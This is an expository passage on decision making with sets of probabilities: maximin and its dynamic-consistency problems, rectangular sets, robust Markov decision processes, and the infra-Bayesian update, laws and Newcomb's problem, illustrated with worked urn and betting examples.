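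Defenders also point out that the agent chooses the set. An agent who finds a probability of 0.05 absurd should leave it out, and it will then have no effect on the maximin choice. This answers the charge that maximin agents must always prepare for the worst imaginable outcome. But it makes the limits of the set very important. In the first example, lowering the upper limit on p from 0.6 to 0.55 raises C's lower expectation from $3.60 to $4.05, and the agent switches from B to C. Few people could say with confidence which of those limits describes their beliefs.

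The reply also depends on what the set represents. If it represents only the agent's information, the maximin rule requires everyone with that information to be as averse to ambiguity as possible. If it represents whatever would explain the agent's choices, a bolder agent has a smaller set, but the set no longer shows what the agent believes. For example, when there are only two states, the Hurwicz rule with α = 0.75 and a range of 0.3 to 0.6 gives every act the same value as maximin with a range of 0.375 to 0.525. We therefore cannot tell from the choices alone whether the agent is moderately cautious with a wide range or very cautious with a narrow one.

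Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, replaces the single set of probability distributions with a series of nested sets, each representing a level of confidence. The agent holds a judgement at a given level only if it is true under every distribution in that level's set, so larger sets represent more confidence. Hill compares the sets to widening groups of scientists, from the leaders of a field to all full professors to all active researchers. The agent can be more confident in a judgement that all the researchers accept than in one that only the leaders share.

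Hill's principle is that an agent needs more confidence in a belief to rely on it when the stakes are higher. A function called the cautiousness coefficient assigns each decision one of the nested sets of distributions, with larger sets for higher stakes. The sets represent the agent's beliefs, and the function represents its attitude to acting on uncertain ones. Unlike the weights in the smooth model, the nested sets only rank distributions, so the agent needn't say how much more plausible one is than another.

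In the example, suppose the agent uses a range of 0.4 to 0.5 for small decisions and 0.3 to 0.6 for large ones, and applies the maximin rule to the corresponding set. At the original stakes, the lower expectations of A, B and C are $4, $4 and $4.50, so the agent chooses C. If every payoff is a thousand times larger, the lower expectations are $3,000, $4,000 and $3,600, so the agent chooses B. An ordinary maximin agent would make the same choice at both scales, and so would a Bayesian whose utility is linear in money.

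This answers the charge of pessimism better than using a single set can, because the agent can be bold when little is at stake without claiming to know more than it does. Hill's example is a doctor who thinks that each of two patients has a two-thirds chance of needing an invasive treatment, although the tests agree for one patient and conflict for the other. Hill suggests that the doctor could reasonably be more cautious about the second patient, while a Bayesian would have to recommend the same treatment for both.

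The agent has to give up certainty independence. Mixing each large payoff with a 99.9 per cent chance of nothing reduces its expected value to that of the corresponding small payoff, so the axiom requires the same ranking in both decisions. The agent also needs a way to decide which choices to evaluate together. If it faced the small decision a thousand times and the same event settled all of them, it would choose C every time and stand to receive $9,000 only if E did not happen. If offered that bet as a single decision, it would have chosen $4,000 for certain instead.

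## Plans made before the evidence and choices made after it

An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it judged best beforehand is still best after each observation. A Bayesian who maximizes expected utility has this property because of the way expected values add up. Suppose that exactly one of the observations E₁, …, Eₙ will occur, and that a plan pays f. Then

E_p(f) = p(E₁)E_p(f | E₁) + … + p(Eₙ)E_p(f | Eₙ).

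The agent's plan for E₁ affects only the first term, so the best overall plan combines the best act after each Eᵢ. If E₁ occurs, the agent compares its acts by E_p(f | E₁), the same quantity it used when planning, so it has no reason to change its mind.

Lower expectations don't add up in this way, because the distribution that is worst for a whole plan may differ from the one that is worst for the rest of the plan after an observation.

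### A reversal in the three-colour urn

Suppose someone draws a ball from the three-colour urn and pays the agent $1 if it is yellow. If it is not yellow, the agent learns only that, and then bets on red or black for a $1 prize. Counting the prize for yellow, planning to bet on black is equivalent to the earlier bet on "black or yellow", which has a lower expectation of 2/3, and planning to bet on red is equivalent to the earlier bet on "red or yellow", which has a lower expectation of 1/3. A maximin agent therefore plans to bet on black.

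Once the agent hears "not yellow", the generalized Bayes rule gives red a range of 1/3 to 1, as before, and black a range of 0 to 2/3. The lower expectation is now 1/3 for a bet on red and 0 for a bet on black, so the agent switches to red. It has carried out the plan it had ranked lower, even though it knew all along that it would hear "not yellow" before choosing.

The agent switches because the prize for yellow was a hedge against an urn with few black balls, and the agent loses that hedge when it learns that the ball is not yellow. A Bayesian with a uniform prior on b, the chance of black, never valued the hedge and is indifferent between red and black both before and after learning this.

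The agent can deal with the conflict in three main ways: commit to the original plan, foresee its later choice and plan around it, or use only sets of distributions for which the conflict cannot arise. Foresight alone does not restore the 2/3 guarantee here, because an agent who knows that it will switch to red can count on only 1/3 from the start. Such an agent would pay up to 33 cents to bind itself to black.

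### Elga's two bets

Foresight is more useful in a problem that *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) made well known among philosophers. An agent knows in advance that they will be offered two bets in quick succession. Bet A loses $10 if some proposition H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both bets earns $5 for certain, so an agent who refuses both gives up $5.

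A Bayesian agent never refuses both bets, because it expects to gain from bet A if its probability for H is below 60 per cent and from bet B if that probability is above 40 per cent. Suppose instead that an agent's probabilities for H range from 10 to 80 per cent. The lowest expected value is then −$5 for bet A and −$7.50 for bet B, so a maximin agent who considers each bet on its own refuses both. Elga concludes that perfectly rational agents must have precise probabilities.

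Elga also considers several ways the agent could avoid refusing both bets. It could value every bet at the midpoint of its range, here 45 per cent, but its betting prices would be as precise as a Bayesian's, and it would lose the main reason for having a range. It could drop the distributions that disagree with its last choice, so that refusing bet A leaves only probabilities of at least 60 per cent. Elga objects that someone who puts on a raincoat would then have to become more confident of rain. Finally, the agent could treat the two refusals as irrational as a sequence, or plan to accept B after refusing A. Elga replies that an agent who cares only about money faces the same consequences from bet B whether or not anyone offered it bet A earlier.

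However, a maximin agent who looks ahead does not refuse both bets. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, works backwards from the second offer. If the agent has refused A, it will refuse B and end with nothing. If it has accepted A, adding B turns a bet with a lower expectation of −$5 into a sure gain of $5, so it will accept B. The agent can see this in advance, so it accepts A. Chandler proves that a maximin agent takes at least one of the bets whatever its range for H, provided it remembers its first choice and is sure it will choose rationally and keep the same beliefs about H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Sahlin and Weirich with the same point, and notes that Elga acknowledged it in an erratum.

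This shows that a rule for sets of distributions can avoid the loss, but the Bayesian agent still has an advantage. It would take at least one of the bets even if the second offer came as a surprise, whereas the maximin agent avoids the loss only if it knows about both offers in advance.

Chandler also shows that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance can still allow an agent to refuse both bets. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defended such rules in 2014, arguing that it is legitimate for a rule merely to permit this. Their argument is hard to accept if the agent can choose between whole plans, because taking both bets is $5 better than taking neither under every distribution. It is more plausible if the agent controls only its present choice and cannot tell what it will do next.

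### When free evidence has a price

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a Bayesian never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before making a decision. If the agent must choose an act a, and will learn which of E₁, …, Eₙ is true, the theorem states that

Σ p(Eₖ) max over a of E_p(a | Eₖ) ≥ max over a of Σ p(Eₖ)E_p(a | Eₖ).

The left side is the value of learning first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The left side is at least as large because the act that is best now is still available after every observation, so the best act after each observation is at least as good.

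"Free" means that learning changes neither the options nor what their outcomes are worth. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give the example of someone who reveals the murderer in a detective novel that the agent planned to read. This evidence costs no money, but it isn't free in Good's sense because it makes the novel less enjoyable.

They test the theorem with two urns, X and Y, which hold ten marbles each. A fair coin selects an urn, someone draws a marble from it, and a bet on the draw gains $3 if the marble is black and loses $1 if it is white. Suppose first that X holds only black marbles and Y only white ones. An agent who doesn't know which urn the coin selected takes the bet and expects to gain $1. An agent who will find out before choosing plans to bet only if the urn is X, and expects to gain $1.50.

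Now suppose the agent knows only that the two urns together contain ten black and ten white marbles. The chance of black is still 1/2 under every distribution in the set, so the bet is still worth $1. But if the agent learns which urn was selected, the chance of black dilates to the range from 0 to 1. The bet's lower expectation falls to −$1, and a maximin agent refuses it. If the agent foresees this refusal, it will pay any amount below $1 to avoid the evidence.

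Good's theorem does not show that every distribution in the set favours learning, even though each is an ordinary probability distribution. Bradley and Steele explain that the theorem assumes the same distribution will also govern the later choice, but the agent makes that choice using the whole set. A distribution that puts all the black marbles in X would favour learning so that the agent could bet on X and refuse on Y, but the agent will refuse in both cases.

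An agent may prefer to choose before seeing evidence even when the evidence reveals nothing about the unknown odds. In the last section, act A paid $10 if an event E happened, act C paid $9 if it didn't, and the probability of E was between 0.3 and 0.6. Now a fair coin, unrelated to E, decides whether the agent gets to choose between them (heads) or must take C (tails). If the agent waits for the coin, it chooses C on heads because C has the higher lower expectation, and the arrangement is worth $3.60. If it must choose before the toss, it picks A for heads as a hedge, and the arrangement is worth $4.65. The agent would therefore pay up to $1.05 to choose without seeing the coin. Bradley and Steele show that the same construction works against any agent with a complete ranking of its options that reverses a preference in this way when it mixes both options with a third.

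They prefer maximality, which allows some options to be incomparable. Under their version of the rule, an agent that is unsure of its later choice considers every choice it might make. For the distribution that puts all the black marbles in X, learning could be worth $1.50, $1, $0 or −$0.50, depending on what the agent then does after each result. They prove that free evidence is always permissible under this rule, because the choices the agent considers always include those that Good's theorem recommends. Paying to avoid the evidence can also be permissible, but it is never required.

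The rule permits an agent to pay $1.40 to avoid learning which urn the coin selected and then take the bet, for an expected loss of 40 cents under every distribution. The agent could instead accept the evidence and refuse the bet at no cost. The rule allows the payment only because the agent cannot be sure that it will refuse. Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for imprecise probabilities does better, but for an agent that can control its later choices, the avoidable loss is a reason to make a plan and follow it.

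### Keeping to the plan

An agent that can commit itself chooses the best complete plan at the start and then carries it out. In the three-colour urn, it bets on black after hearing "not yellow" and keeps its guarantee of 2/3. In Elga's problem, it plans to take both bets.

Free evidence also becomes harmless again if the agent commits to a plan before seeing it. The agent can still plan to do anything it could have done without the evidence, whatever it learns, so learning can only add plans. In the two-urn example, the agent can plan to take the bet whichever urn the coin selected, and that plan is worth $1 under every distribution.

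The objection is that such an agent must let its choices depend on prizes it can no longer win. Imagine two agents who both hear that the ball is not yellow. One would have won $1 if it had been yellow, and the other would have won nothing. They have the same information and face the same two bets, but the first should bet on black and the second on red. Elga's complaint about plans applies here too. An agent who cares only about money and doesn't mind breaking a plan seems to have no reason to keep one.

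Supporters of this policy, known as resolute choice, reply that agents who keep their plans do better by their own standards. In the urn example, keeping to the plan doubles the guarantee. This is a good reason to become an agent that keeps its plans, but it is less clear that it gives an agent without such a commitment a reason to bet on black after the evidence has arrived. A resolute agent also has to remember its original credal set and the prizes on branches that did not occur. The infra-Bayesian update avoids the reversal by storing what it needs from those branches in the updated belief.

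### Restricting the set

The third response is to identify which sets never cause a reversal. Epstein and Schneider (2002) did this in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* for an agent who follows the maximin rule after every observation. If payoffs come only at the end, such an agent is dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it updates by the generalized Bayes rule.

A set C is rectangular if the agent can take the probabilities of the next observation from one member, combine them with conditional distributions from any other members, and always end up with a distribution that is in C. For a single observation, this means that C contains

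m(E₁)p₁(· | E₁) + … + m(Eₙ)pₙ(· | Eₙ)

for all members m, p₁, …, pₙ. If there are several observations in a row, the same condition must hold at every step. The worst case after E₁ then places no limit on the worst case after E₂, so the lower expectation breaks up much as a Bayesian's expected value does:

L(f) = min over m in C of [m(E₁)L(f | E₁) + … + m(Eₙ)L(f | Eₙ)].

If one plan is at least as good as another after every observation, this formula makes it at least as good beforehand.

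The urn's credal set is not rectangular. It contains a distribution under which the ball is certain not to be yellow (b = 2/3), and another under which a ball that is not yellow is certain to be red (b = 0). Combining the first distribution's probability that the ball is not yellow with the second's probability that such a ball is red gives red a probability of 1. The reverse combination gives 1/9. The smallest rectangular set containing the original therefore lets the probability of red range from 1/9 to 1, although the agent knows that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red.

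| Bet if the ball is not yellow | Lower expectation before the draw | After "not yellow" | Before the draw, with the rectangular set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

The agent is now consistent only because it prefers red from the beginning, and it has lost the preference for "black or yellow" that the credal set was meant to explain. Epstein and Schneider find the same reversal in a milder version of the urn, where the chance of black is between 1/6 and 1/2. The guarantee for "red or yellow" stays at 1/2, while that for "black or yellow" falls from 2/3 to 4/9. They accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in such cases.

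Rectangularity also depends on what the agent will learn and in what order. If the agent were going to learn whether the ball is red, the original set would already be rectangular, since the chance of red is 1/3 under every distribution. An agent that doesn't know what it will learn first cannot tell how much to enlarge its set.

Epstein and Schneider respond that the enlarged set represents the agent's preferences, which also reflect its reasoning backwards from later choices, so the set need not match the probability laws that the agent considers possible. This is a reasonable defence of their model as an account of choice. But a credal set is supposed to represent the agent's beliefs, and an agent who has counted the red balls does not believe that the next one is certain to be red.

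Rectangularity is more natural when each step has its own unknown odds. In one of Epstein and Schneider's examples, a quantity rises or falls by one unit each period, and the chance of a rise can be anywhere in a fixed interval each time. The modeller can choose the set of distributions for each step freely, and these sets determine a unique rectangular set for the whole process. A ball around a distribution for a whole history, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is generally not rectangular. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent use such balls, with an update tied to one chosen plan. According to Epstein and Schneider, Hansen and Sargent's agent is consistent only in comparisons with that plan.

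### Whether the conflicts discredit sets

An agent who values hedges may abandon its plans and pay to avoid information, or it may have to consider options that are no longer available. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argued in their 2009 critique that such problems count against treating ambiguity aversion as rational. They attribute the common choices in Ellsberg's urn to everyday habits.

Marciano Siniscalchi replied in the same year that the behaviour results from trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. The two-urn example illustrates such a trade-off. Before learning which urn the coin selected, the agent can make a bet with known odds. Afterwards it has more information but can no longer make that bet. Paying to keep the bet available is sensible for an agent that knows how it will decide later.

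The reply explains the payment, but the payment is still a loss. In the three-colour urn, an agent that cannot commit itself gives up half of its guarantee. A Bayesian never faces this kind of loss by its own standards, but it avoids the loss by being indifferent to hedges against unknown odds. A person who thinks such hedges matter has a reason to accept some conflict between earlier plans and later choices, particularly when they can make a binding commitment, such as a contract.

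### Robust Markov decision processes

Rectangular sets have a practical advantage: they let an agent solve a long decision problem one step at a time. At each step of a Markov decision process, the agent observes a state s, chooses an action a, moves to the next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a, and receives a reward r(s, a, s′). A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

In a robust Markov decision process, each pair of a state and an action has a set P(s, a) of possible distributions for the next state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed expected total reward. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, proved that if the sets combine in a rectangular way, the agent can find it by working backwards from the last step N:

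V_N(s) = r_N(s)

Vₙ(s) = max over a of { min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)[r(s, a, s′) + Vₙ₊₁(s′)] }

Here r_N(s) is the reward for finishing in state s, and Vₙ(s) is the best guarantee from step n onwards. Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui independently studied the same recursion in a problem about routing aircraft. Both papers appeared in journals in 2005.

Suppose a machine will run for two days and can then be sold for $10 if it still works. Running it hard earns $10 a day, with a 10 to 40 per cent chance that it breaks down at the end of the day. Running it gently earns $6 a day, with a 0 to 10 per cent chance of a breakdown. A broken machine earns nothing and cannot be sold. On the second day, running it hard guarantees an expected 10 + 0.6 × 10 = $16, and running it gently guarantees 6 + 0.9 × 10 = $15. An agent who chooses the higher guarantee would therefore run it hard that day,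 so a machine that still works that morning is worth $16. On the first day, the guarantees are 10 + 0.6 × 16 = $19.60 for running it hard and 6 + 0.9 × 16 = $20.40 for running it gently, so the agent starts gently. An agent who took the midpoints of the ranges as the true chances would run the machine hard on both days.

Iyengar describes the recursion as a game in which an opponent sees the policy and then picks the worst distribution at each step. Rectangularity means the opponent's choice at one step doesn't restrict its choices at later ones. Shapiro (2014) uses this step-by-step decomposition as the definition of rectangularity. An analyst can estimate the probabilities from past data and use a confidence region around the estimates as the set. For several families of such regions, Iyengar found that the robust problem takes only modestly more computation than the ordinary one. The increase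 is typically a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

The independence between steps can make the agent too cautious. Suppose a contract pays $100 if a part passes its first test and fails its second. The part's chance of failing is the same in both tests, but could be anything from 30 to 60 per cent. If the chance is q, the contract is worth $100 × (1 − q)q, which is at least $21. The recursion guarantees only $12, because it allows a 60 per cent chance of failing the first test and a 30 per cent chance of failing the second. Iyengar warns that assuming independence is especially troublesome when there is no final step, but shows that the effects are not serious if the agent may only use policies that always make the same choice in the same state.

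Requiring the chances to stay the same makes the problem much harder to solve in general. The unknown chances multiply one another, as in (1 − q)q, so the agent can no longer find the worst case by considering each step separately. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem proved in 2013 that without rectangularity, even finding the guaranteed value of one fixed policy is NP-hard. A fast method for every such problem would therefore also give fast methods for a large class of problems that have no known fast method.

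They also studied a weaker condition that keeps the problem tractable. The opponent still chooses independently in each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked. Under Iyengar's condition, the opponent can pick the worst distribution for each action separately, so the agent gains nothing by randomizing. When the choices are linked, a distribution that is bad for one action may be good for another, so the best policy may have to randomize, as it did between acts A and C.

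## How an infra-Bayesian agent represents hypotheses and updates them

After each observation, an infra-Bayesian agent can apply the maximin rule to its updated belief alone and still carry out the plan it judged best at the start, so it doesn't need a separate commitment to that plan.

### Distributions with a scale and an offset

The basic object is the a-measure: a probability distribution μ multiplied by a scale λ, together with an offset c. Neither λ nor c can be negative. (Kosoy and Appel write b for the offset, but in the urn examples b is the chance of black.) With utilities between 0 and 1, an a-measure a gives a payoff f the value

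a(f) = λE_μ(f) + c.

*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* (2020), one of the theory's original posts, interprets a scale λ below 1 as roughly the probability that the agent's situation arises at all, and the offset c as the utility the agent can expect from the cases where it doesn't. If an agent has a 60 per cent chance of being allowed to bet on a fair coin, and otherwise receives a utility of 0.5, then λ is 0.6 and c is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A bet on heads that yields a utility of 1 if it wins therefore has a value of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.5.

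An infradistribution is a set H of a-measures that gives each payoff its lowest value over the set:

L(f) = min a(f) over all a in H.

The set must be nonempty, closed and convex. It must also be normalized, so that a payoff of 0 in every state has value 0 and a payoff of 1 in every state has value 1. By convention, the set also includes everything one could add without lowering the value of any payoff. Two different infradistributions therefore assign different values to at least one payoff. A credal set is the special case in which every a-measure that matters for the minimum has λ = 1 and c = 0.

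One can also describe an infradistribution by the properties of L, without mentioning sets. L is normalized, never falls when a payoff improves, satisfies a continuity condition, and is concave, which means that the average of two payoffs is worth at least the average of their values. Walley's coherent buying prices have two further properties that infradistributions need not have. Doubling a gamble doubles its price, and adding a sure dollar to a gamble adds a dollar to its price.

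This extra freedom covers some rules that looked like rivals to maximin. The smooth model with φ(x) = −e^(−kx) values an act at −(1/k) log Σ wᵢe^(−kxᵢ), where xᵢ is the act's expected utility under candidate i. By a standard identity, this equals the minimum of

Σ qᵢxᵢ + D(q, w)/k

over all alternative weights q, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The smooth agent is therefore an infra-Bayesian one that considers every reweighting of its prior w, each with an offset that grows with its distance from w. The offset works as a handicap, because a far-fetched reweighting has to make the act look very bad before it can be the minimum.

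### The update

Suppose the agent observes an event E, and let g(ω) be the utility it would have received in each state ω outside E. The update restricts each a-measure to the states in E without rescaling it, and adds the expected utility from the excluded states, λ Σ μ(ω)g(ω) over all ω outside E, to its offset. It then renormalizes the set by subtracting the same constant from every offset and dividing every a-measure by the same number, so that payoffs of 0 and 1 again have the values 0 and 1.

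If f⋆g stands for the payoff that equals f inside E and g outside it, the result is

L(f | E, g) = [L(f⋆g) − L(0⋆g)] / [L(1⋆g) − L(0⋆g)].

In the three-colour urn, the agent hears that the ball is not yellow and then bets $1 on red or black. Restricting a distribution in the credal set to red and black leaves probability 1/3 on red and b on black. If yellow would have paid $1, the offset is 2/3 − b. A bet on red is then worth 1/3 + 2/3 − b = 1 − b, which has a lowest value of 1/3, and a bet on black is always worth b + 2/3 − b = 2/3. The agent therefore bets on black, as it had planned, whereas under the generalized Bayes rule it switched to red. If yellow would have paid nothing, the offset is 0, the lowest values are 1/3 for red and 0 for black, and the agent bets on red.

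| Prize for yellow | Offset | Red, before renormalizing | Black, before renormalizing | Red, after | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2/3 − b | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 50 cents | 1/3 − b/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The value of 1 for red in the last row means that, from the standpoint of the original plan, a bet on red guarantees as much as a promise of $1 for any ball that isn't yellow. Both guarantee 1/3, because the urn may contain no black balls. The value does not mean that the agent expects to win.

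The middle row needs the offset. With a 50-cent prize for yellow, a bet that pays 50 cents on black and a bet that pays $1 on black both have an updated value of 1/2. No credal set could produce these values, because under a credal set doubling the bet would double its value. Updating a credal set therefore usually produces something that is not a credal set.

In the formula, the updated value of f is the original value of the complete plan f⋆g, minus a constant and divided by a positive number. Neither number depends on f, so the agent stays consistent because updating cannot change its ranking of plans. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* proves the same result for agents whose actions affect what they observe. For these agents, one continuation is better than another after the update exactly when the complete plan containing it was better at the start. The order of the evidence also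 doesn't matter, provided g stays the same.

When the set contains a single distribution p, the update reduces to Bayes' rule. The expected value of f⋆g is then p(E)E_p(f | E) plus the expected utility from outside E. The subtraction removes the second term, and dividing by p(E) leaves E_p(f | E). Because the utility from outside E cancels, a Bayesian never has to keep track of it.

With several distributions, the important difference is that the generalized Bayes rule divides each distribution by its own probability for the evidence, whereas the infra-Bayesian update divides them all by the same number. This matters even when yellow pays nothing. Suppose that after hearing "not yellow" the agent can take a sure 50 cents instead of betting on red. Before the agent hears anything, planning to take the 50 cents guarantees only 1/6 of a dollar, because the offer may come up just a third of the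 time, while planning to bet on red guarantees 1/3. Under the generalized Bayes rule, the agent abandons the better plan after hearing "not yellow", because red's lower probability is now 1/3 and the bet therefore guarantees less than 50 cents. The infra-Bayesian agent still bets on red.

The denominator, L(1⋆g) − L(0⋆g), takes the place of the probability of the evidence. It measures how much the agent's guarantee depends on what happens inside E, given what the agent would have received elsewhere. In the urn, it is 1 when yellow pays $1 and 1/3 when yellow pays nothing. If it is 0, nothing that happens inside E can affect the guarantee, and the update is undefined, like conditioning on an event of probability zero.

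### Whether unrealized payoffs should matter

So two agents with the same credal set and the same evidence can end up with different beliefs. If yellow would have paid $1, the updated infradistribution gives every bet the value it would have under a single distribution with 1/3 on red and 2/3 on black. If yellow would have paid nothing, every bet gets the value it would have if the ball were certainly red.

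The argument for the update is that it gives the agent the benefits of commitment without requiring a contract or a memory of every branch. A prize for yellow is also part of the decision problem, because it determines whether a bet on black completes a hedge.

One can object that a belief should represent what the evidence supports, and the evidence about the urn does not depend on prizes. An agent can't hand its infra-Bayesian belief to someone with different goals. A defender can answer that the updated infradistribution is a tool for choosing, and that anyone who wants a report on the urn can still condition the original credal set. Using the two for different purposes is reasonable, but it gives up the separation between beliefs and tastes that expected utility theory provides.

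The dependence on prizes can also produce strange inferences. Suppose the bag holds either two or eight black balls out of ten, with every weighting of the two possibilities allowed. The agent sees two black balls and can bet $1 on the colour of the third. If any other pair of draws would have paid it $1, the bet on black is worth 38/45 before renormalizing and the bet on white 24/45, so it bets on black. If any other pair would have paid nothing, the values are 0 for black and 1/45 for white, so it bets on white, even though the eight-black bag was 28 times as likely to produce the draws it saw. This is the correct maximin plan because the worst case is the two-black bag, with which the agent rarely gets to bet. An agent that finds this choice absurd has a reason to put weights on the two bags.

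Calculating g is difficult in practice because the agent must know what it would have done in every situation that did not arise. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* describes this as a theoretical ideal that real agents fall short of.

### Laws

In the urn example, the agent's actions don't affect what it observes. When actions do affect observations, a hypothesis has to cover every way the agent might behave. A policy here chooses each action based on the whole history of actions and observations so far. An environment gives the probability of each observation given the history so far and the agent's latest action, so a policy and an environment together determine one distribution over histories.

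A law maps each policy to a credal set over histories. The simplest way to construct a law is to take a set of environments, run each policy in all of them, and form the closed convex hull of the resulting distributions for that policy. A policy's value under the law is its lowest expected utility over its credal set. The corresponding objects in the original posts are "belief functions", which assign sets of a-measures to policies. The *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* now carries a note that the series is no longer recommended to newcomers, partly because its notation is obsolete.

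A law is meant to be true of an environment that the agent could never fully describe. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb (2025) points out that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis with greater computational complexity than its own, a limit Gelb calls irreflexivity. This limit applies whenever an agent models a world that contains the agent itself, its future versions, or other agents as capable as it is. Gelb quotes Kosoy's remark that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", since every hypothesis in their prior is simple enough for them to compute.

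Gelb illustrates the problem with a coin that lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. A learner using Laplace's rule assumes that the tosses are independent and the coin's bias is constant. After the first seven tosses, it gives heads a probability of 2/3, but the next eight tosses are all tails. After fifteen, it gives tails a probability of 65 per cent, but the next sixteen are all heads, and its predictions never converge as the pattern continues.

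A suitable law would be "every run lasts longer than all the earlier tosses combined." After seeing the first of the eight tails, a learner who knows this law can safely bet that the next seven tosses will also be tails. The law sets only a minimum length for each run, so it would still be true if a person chose the lengths for private reasons, as long as each run met the minimum.

A reader of Gelb's post questioned whether complexity is the real obstacle. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of its largest group of mutually connected points or the size of its largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute in general, but a learner can tell them apart with one query. If the learner submits a network of n points that are all connected to one another, the first function returns n and the second returns 1. A reply accepted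 the example but called such cases contrived, and argued that it is implausible that anyone could specify a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. This seems right for agents in the open world, though Bayesian methods may still work in small problems where someone can list the possibilities.

In Gelb's other example, a powerful predictor named Omega chooses which of two yes-or-no questions to ask. Each question has an even chance of the answer "yes". The agent may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if it is right and losing $1 if it is wrong. A Bayesian who thinks "yes" and "no" are equally likely accepts the bet. But the Bayesian's intended answers to the two questions are both right only a quarter of the time, so three times in four Omega can ask a question that the Bayesian will get wrong, for an average loss of 47.5 cents. An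 agent whose credal set allows any connection between the answers and Omega's choice refuses to bet, because every bet has a negative lower expectation.

A Bayesian who suspected Omega could also refuse the bet, by giving weight to the hypothesis that Omega picks questions adversarially, which weakens the example as an objection to Bayesianism. Gelb argues that this requires the Bayesian either to model Omega or to accept an odd causal story in which its own answer changes the truth. An agent with a credal set needs to do neither, but if Omega actually chose questions by tossing a coin, that agent would turn down an average profit of 5 cents a round.

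The agent could solve its problem with an unpredictable coin of its own, since random answers are right half the time whichever question Omega asks. The theory does not assume that the agent has such a coin. Policies in the theory are deterministic, and an agent that wants to randomize has to consult a device whose output counts as an observation. A law can then allow for the environment influencing the device.

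### Weights between laws, sets within them

An agent with several laws can place a prior on them. If the weights are w₁, …, wₙ, the value of a policy π is

V(π) = w₁L₁(π) + … + wₙLₙ(π),

where Lᵢ(π) is the policy's lowest expected utility under law i. The agent averages between laws and takes the minimum within each. If every law contains a single environment, this is the Bayesian mixture. If there is only one law, it is the maximin rule.

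When evidence arrives, the agent updates each law separately and changes the weights to

wᵢ′ = wᵢPᵢ/(w₁P₁ + … + wₙPₙ),

where Pᵢ is the denominator of the infra-Bayesian update for law i. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with Pᵢ in place of the probability of the evidence.

The weights let an agent come to doubt a law. Under the generalized Bayes rule, an agent that assumed each toss has a chance of heads between 0.2 and 0.8 could not doubt this, even after 950 heads in 1,000 tosses. Suppose the agent also considers a law under which the chance is always between 0.9 and 0.99, and gives each law a weight of 1/2. A bet that pays $1 on heads is then worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 55 cents. The maximin rule applied to both laws together would value it at 20 cents.

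If the first toss lands heads and tails would have paid nothing, each Pᵢ is the law's lower probability of heads. The weight on the second law rises to 0.9/1.1, about 82 per cent, and a bet on heads at the next toss is worth 77 cents. If tails would have paid $1, each Pᵢ is the law's upper probability of heads. The weight then rises only to 0.99/1.79, about 55 per cent, and the bet is worth 59 cents. Unrealized payoffs therefore affect the weights as well as the sets. In this example the difference shrinks with more tosses. After 950 heads in 1,000 tosses, the second law has almost all the weight, whether every other sequence would have paid $1 or nothing.

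Some readers find the structure hard to justify because it has three levels: a probability distribution over laws, a set within each law, and a probability distribution for each member of the set. It seems odd to average over laws but assume the worst case within each one. It is also unclear what a probability for a law could mean, given that the agent uses laws because it cannot assign probabilities to the truth.

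Kosoy has replied that averaging regret over a prior and bounding it in the worst case are both standard in the theory of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards), and that the infra-Bayesian versions are direct analogues. Kosoy has added that the prior is optional, since a theorem can instead bound the regret for every law in a class, as Kosoy's own papers do. Kosoy has also replied that an agent with no grounds for choosing weights could hold a set of priors over laws, which includes both approaches as special cases.

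To interpret the weights, Kosoy suggests starting with a prior that favours simple hypotheses but is too hard to compute with, and replacing each hypothesis with a manageable law that is true of it but less detailed. The laws inherit the hypotheses' weights. The weights can also be seen as a way to require good performance under most laws while being more lenient about complicated ones, which take longer to learn.

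The second interpretation is easier to defend. Laws can overlap. For example, a coin with a constant chance of 0.6 satisfies both "between 0.2 and 0.8" and "between 0.5 and 0.7". The weights on such laws add up to 1, so they cannot be the probabilities that each law is true, because both laws are true of this coin. The weights still make sense as a way of budgeting for learning. This justification is weaker when the agent faces a decision only once, and the agent is then back to choosing weights without grounds for them.

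### Newcomb's problem and Nirvana

Besides unrealizable environments, infra-Bayesianism is meant to handle environments that can simulate the agent and treat it better or worse now depending on what it will do later (AXRP podcast, 2021).

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only a closed box, or both that box and an open box that holds $1. A predictor called Omega has already put $100 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise, Omega left it empty. In the simplest version, Omega's predictions are always right.

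A law can express this directly because its output depends on the policy. It maps "take one box" to a history in which the closed box is full, and "take both" to one in which it is empty. The policies are worth $100 and $1 respectively, so the agent takes one box. Under the law, the closed box is never full for an agent that takes both or empty for an agent that takes one. The argument that the contents are already settled, and that taking both therefore gains a free dollar, depends on comparing those impossible combinations.

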